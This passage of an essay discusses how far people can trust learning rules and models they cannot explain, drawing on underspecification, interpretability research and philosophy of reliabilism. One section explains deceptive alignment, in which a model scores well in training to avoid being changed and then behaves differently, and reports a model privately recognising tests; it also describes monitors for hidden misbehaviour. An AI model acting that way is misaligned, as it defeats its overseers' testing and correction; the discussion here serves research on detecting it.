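D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same thing in large models. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers' accuracy was almost identical on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on altered ones, such as pixelated photographs. Models that detect eye disease likewise differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere.

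The optimizer partly determines which of these models a user gets, as in the share-price forecasts by Cortesi and colleagues. Tests on altered data can show whether a discovered rule tends to produce one kind of model, but only for the alterations somebody thinks to try.

### Aims that the score doesn't reveal

The differences may matter more if the model plans ahead. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues considered models that themselves search for actions that best serve some aim. Training selects such a model for its score, so its aim only has to produce high scores during training. For example, an agent might earn a reward for reaching a door in levels where the door is always red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would earn the same reward. In a level with a grey door and a red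 box, a capable agent that aims for red things would go to the box.

More tests with doors of other colours would expose that agent, but Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which more testing might not help. If a model has an aim that extends beyond training, and understands that training will change it if it scores badly, it has a reason to do well in training whatever its aim is. They call this deceptive alignment. Such a model could score perfectly until it judged that training and testing were over, and then behave differently.

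In 2019 this argument had no experimental example, but researchers have since observed some of what it requires. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers, while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. These cases aren't evidence of a hidden aim, but they undermine the statistics, because a margin of error for behaviour in tests applies to behaviour in use only if the model acts the same way in both.

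### Looking inside the trained model

If people can't tell from a model's behaviour what it is aiming for, they can try to look at its internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, by breaking them down into components that people can interpret. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on safety work that it expects to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing its causes.

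One reason is that reading what models write has become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

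The natural language autoencoder, the method that exposed Opus 4.6's awareness of tests, is one of these tools. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a list of internal numbers into a description in words, and the other learns to turn the description back into the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals. The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so people accept this tool, itself a trained network, partly on its results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training anyway, and they checked their main findings by other methods.

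Those other methods matter because an explanation can look convincing even when there is nothing to explain. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular techniques produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to detect a dead salmon responding to human emotions. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An easy first test is to run the same tool on an untrained network.

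Researchers can also plant a flaw and see whether an investigator finds it. In one such benchmark, AI agents with natural language autoencoders were better than agents without them at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. This is good evidence that the tool can find some hidden problems, but weaker evidence that a model is safe when the tool finds nothing, since a flaw that arises by itself may be harder to detect than a planted one.

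Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from complete reverse engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about that goal. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Much of the earlier pessimism came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer seemed to have a single clear job. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the model size or training data.

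Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, designers could choose architectures partly for how readable their neurons are, which none of the architecture searches so far has done. Someone would still have to use the labels on millions of neurons to work out what the whole model will do in a new situation.

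## Whether reliability is enough to justify trust

Statistical bounds and guards give people reasons to use a learning rule they can't explain. Philosophers have argued for decades about how good such reasons are, first over computer proofs and later over scientific simulations and medical software. Some hold that a process with a good record deserves trust even if nobody can follow it. Critics answer that a record shows only how the process performed under the conditions in which the record was collected.

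### Opacity that effort can remove

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person does not know at the time all the steps that bear on whether to believe its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits.

Thompson did not understand his circuit in 1997, but most of it was understood after two years of work. Training a large model involves too many changes for anyone to check individually. When the Lion team trained a language model with 7.5 billion weights for about 100,000 steps, it made some 750 trillion changes to individual weights. Checking one per second would take about 24 million years.

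Adam, which people designed, would have made just as many changes. Nearly every large training run is essentially opaque, whoever designed the learning rule, so the opacity of training can't be a reason to reject only the rules that machines discover. An objection to those must concern the rules themselves, which people can often come to understand with effort.

Mathematics can also make it unnecessary to follow the steps. Humphreys points out that if someone found an exact solution to equations that now need a simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Something similar happened with Lion. Nobody has followed the 750 trillion changes, but theorists proved that weight decay limits the size of every weight, so a person who wants to know only how large the weights can get no longer needs to follow the changes.

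### The case for trusting a record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept that people can't check most simulations step by step, and argue that they can still be justified in believing the results. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example was an espresso machine. A bad machine may produce one good cup by luck, but

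P(next cup is good | the machine is reliable) > P(next cup is good | the first cup was luck)

Durán and Formanek replace the machine with a simulation and the coffee with its results. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share
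- a history of successful and failed uses of the techniques
- the judgement of experts

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other followed travel between regions. Both predicted nearly the same peak time, but the second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be infected. The predicted timing therefore deserves more confidence than the predicted size of the epidemic.

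Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as strong evidence and expert judgement as fairly weak, though they offer no way to measure the difference. Unlike Goldman, they also require each source to be reliable itself, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends. For discovered algorithms, the chain can fail at an early step. Sakana AI's search for fast kernels, for example, used a faulty correctness check as a form of verification.

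In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended a similar view of AI in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and nobody was sure why lithium stabilises mood even after half a century of use. Meanwhile, plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people know the causes well enough to calculate how much weight a bridge can bear.

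Machine learning is probably closer to medicine. Batch normalization also spread with a theory that later experiments contradicted. But the comparison sets a high standard for testing. By London's figures, half of the drugs that reach phase III trials, the last big test before approval, fail there despite good results in earlier tests. Proxy tasks are like those earlier tests, so a learning rule that has succeeded only on small networks may still fail on large ones.

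### The record of a new learning rule

Goldman's example doesn't settle what should count as the machine here. A search produces rules, a rule produces trained models, and a model produces answers. Each has its own track record, and a good record at one level is weak evidence about the next. For instance, half of the Lion team's searches began to meta-overfit early, so a rule needs evidence of its own reliability beyond having come from such a search.

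| Source | What a new rule usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | a check that the code computes the rule | a specification of what it means to learn well |
| Validation | benchmark scores, sometimes on held-out tasks | results at the scale where people will use it |
| Robustness | similar results from repeated searches | agreement between differently designed searches |
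| History | the history of any familiar parts | years of use by people who didn't invent it |
| Expert judgement | a review of the code, if it is readable | experts who have worked with similar rules |

Robustness is easy to overestimate. AutoML-Zero's unexplained sine formula kept reappearing, but always in the same kind of search on the same kind of task. Robustness in Durán and Formanek's sense requires models that differ in structure, because similar models can make the same mistake.

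A learning rule that lacks a track record can acquire one, as Lion has since 2023, though independent tests have been less favorable than its first results. But somebody has to use a rule before it has a track record, and it makes sense for the first users to be people who can afford a failed training run.

### When conditions change

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Such explanations are sometimes wrong, because one that matched the black box in every case would be the same model, and users can't tell when they are wrong. Rudin also thinks people exaggerate how much accuracy they would lose by using interpretable models. Three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted whether defendants would be rearrested about as well as COMPAS, a commercial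 system whose workings are secret.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a program for explaining a black box is opaque too, so it only moves the problem. This is a fair criticism of added explanations, but Rudin's main proposal is to replace the black box with a readable model. Durán and Jongsma suggest that this might defeat the purpose of using AI, which would be true only if the readable model were clearly worse. They also waver on how much transparency matters. In their abstract they say that reliabilism does not require it, but later they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

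Rudin's advice to use interpretable models works well where a readable version of the algorithm exists. Google's scheduling formula beat the neural-network approach, and the two-line DPO matched the network it came from. Nobody has a readable version of DiscoRL, so following the advice would mean giving up whatever advantage DiscoRL offers.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability on different grounds, against the charge that preferring it is a "lethal prejudice". Clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that preference alone gives designers a reason to take interpretability seriously, because an accurate system can't save patients if doctors won't use it.

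The hardest case for reliabilism is a model whose accurate record becomes misleading when conditions change. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the data made asthma look protective. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital used the prediction to send them home, they would lose the care that had made the prediction accurate. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred models they could read, so that they could find the weight on asthma and correct it.

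London replies that the prediction was correct about who dies under standard care, which is what the data could show. People should therefore approve a system only for uses they have tested, find out where it stops being accurate, and keep checking it afterwards. This is good advice for learning rules too, and a guard that monitors the loss does part of this automatically.

Past reliability is harder to rely on when every use is new. A hospital will treat roughly the same kinds of patient next year, but a company training its largest model yet has no earlier run of that size to check. It must decide which differences from past runs matter, and partly understanding the algorithm can help. For instance, anyone who reads VAD-CFR's code can see that it depends on the scale of payoffs before it fails. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues' analysis of learned optimizers did not predict any failures,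 so explaining how an algorithm works doesn't guarantee that people will foresee how it fails.

Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that a reliable result justifies a belief, but not yet an action. Suppose a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Among doctors who believe it, some would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also discuss this gap between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons for fear.

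*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds the argument against black boxes compelling for systems that act autonomously, but not for every medical AI that lacks an explanation. This argument is usually weaker against a learning rule, because engineers can test the model it trains before anyone relies on it. Such testing is not enough if the rule keeps changing a model already in use, or if it causes a flaw that the tests can't detect.

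### Evidence that links a model to its subject

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, thinks transparency gets too much attention. She argues that the main limit on what people can understand from a model is a lack of evidence connecting it to the thing it models. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can help doctors understand the disease, even if they can't follow its calculations, because independent research links the appearance of a mole to cancer. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces does not provide that kind of understanding, however accurate it is, because no comparable research supports a link between facial appearance and sexual orientation.

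Discovered learning rules support Sullivan's first point. The formula e^g − e^m is fully visible but still not understood. The evidence she asks for would link a feature of a learning rule to a feature of the tasks on which it works. AutoML-Zero provided a little of this evidence. Some of its searches added noise inside the network when training examples were scarce, and none did when there were more, so the noise probably helps when data are scarce. The sine formula is similarly linked to tasks with ten categories instead of two, but nobody has explained why the number of categories should matter.

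Researchers can gather such evidence by changing the tasks and watching the results, without examining the rule itself. Doing that for VeLO would take a lot of work, but it is possible. Readable code mostly reduces the work, because researchers can use it to decide which changes to try.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that none of these can occur in a smallest map needing five colours. The second part took a computer more than 1,000 hours of calculation, which no person could repeat by hand.

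The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a person could survey a proof, meaning check it from beginning to end. Mathematicians believed the four-colour theorem partly because they trusted a machine, much as physicists trust an instrument. Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician named Simon who, after many successes, starts announcing theorems whose proofs are too long to write out. Simon's colleagues can confirm only some of these theorems, but accept them all because of his reputation. Durán and Formanek took their idea of surveying a computation from Tymoczko.

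Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is a way of checking it and isn't part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in reply that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, and therefore on the reliability of whoever did them. Both replies have held up well. A proof assistant checked the four-colour theorem in 2005, and in November 2026 several independent Lean checkers accepted the far longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

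These replies defend knowing that a theorem is true. Knowing why is a further achievement, which even a very short proof may not provide. Take the formula

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

One proof assumes the formula for n, adds the next number and gets the formula for n + 1:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

Since the formula holds for n = 1, it holds for every n. Another proof is to write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Both proofs are conclusive, but only the second shows how to add 3 + 7 + 11 + 15. The four columns each come to 18, so the sum is 4 × 18/2 = 36.

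People can use a theorem safely without such an insight, because the proof covers every case. A learning rule has been tested only on the tasks somebody tried, so its users have to extrapolate, and they would need to know why it works to judge how far they can. In this respect, a discovered learning rule is more like Simon than a proof assistant.

### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by computer

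Physicists have designs that they could simulate before they could explain. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, compares laser light from two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long. The lengths of the arms change very slightly when a wave passes. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better layouts of lasers and mirrors for such detectors. They started from a grid of adjustable optical parts, with up to 187 settings in the smallest version, and had a program tune the settings to make the simulated detector as sensitive as possible.

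After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the search found more than 50 designs that did better in simulation than Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, even with Voyager's settings tuned for the same signals. One design, for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect events 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large (4.1³).

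The simulator rests on well-tested physics, so its results deserve more trust than a proxy task's, but the search still found gaps in the evaluator. Krenn and colleagues measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the search produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. The main search also left out thermal noise, caused by heat in the mirror coatings. The team later calculated this noise for simplified versions of the designs and found it unacceptably high in those with short cavities between mirrors. They optimized these again with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. The team caught this problem through their knowledge of detectors in general, so expert judgement may rank higher than Durán and Formanek place it.

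To understand the designs, Krenn and colleagues removed every part that made little difference, much as Thompson had clamped the cells of his circuit, and then explained three of them in detail. In the design for detecting supernovae, light pushes on 10-gram mirrors, and their movement alters the light. This mechanism, a new version of the known optical spring effect, amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding much less noise. The neutron-star design was the least intuitive, and the team gave up half of its sensitivity to simplify the layout.

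Only three of the AI's more than 50 detector designs have been explained, but Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") still goes too far in saying that nobody grasps why the AI's detector design works. Physicists also have a good chance of explaining more, because they know the equations for every mirror and beam. Someone studying a learned optimizer also knows every operation, but has no comparable theory of how those operations will affect a much larger network.

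### Using a rule and knowing why it works

Mario Krenn's experience shows that the standard for trusting a result depends on its purpose. When he was a student in Vienna, he and his group couldn't find a setup that would produce the quantum effects they wanted. He wrote a search program in a few hours, left it running overnight and found a proposed solution in the morning, according to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*. A setup that worked was enough for that purpose. Krenn now expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He calls this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. He hopes that other tools, perhaps also AI, will break such solutions into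 manageable pieces.

An engineer can reasonably use an unexplained rule if its tests resemble the job ahead, somebody is watching for failure, and a failure would do limited harm. Google's scheduling formula meets all three conditions, even though nobody has published a reason why it favors emptier machines. Scientific knowledge of how learning works has to go beyond the tests. The limit that weight decay sets on Lion's weights does this because it also applies to future training runs, while Lion's 88.3% on ImageNet is the result of one experiment.

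There may be a kind of knowledge between knowing that a rule works and understanding why. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters study ideas from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, by solving positions instead of reading explanations. According to Newsroom America's summary, they solved more puzzles afterwards, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas explicitly. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, but learning rules might. Researchers could practise predicting which of two rules will do better on a new task, then run both to find out. Anyone who became good at this could give an engineer useful advice. Other scientists would still want reasons they could check, and nobody could supply those in what Anthropic's researchers call "alien science".
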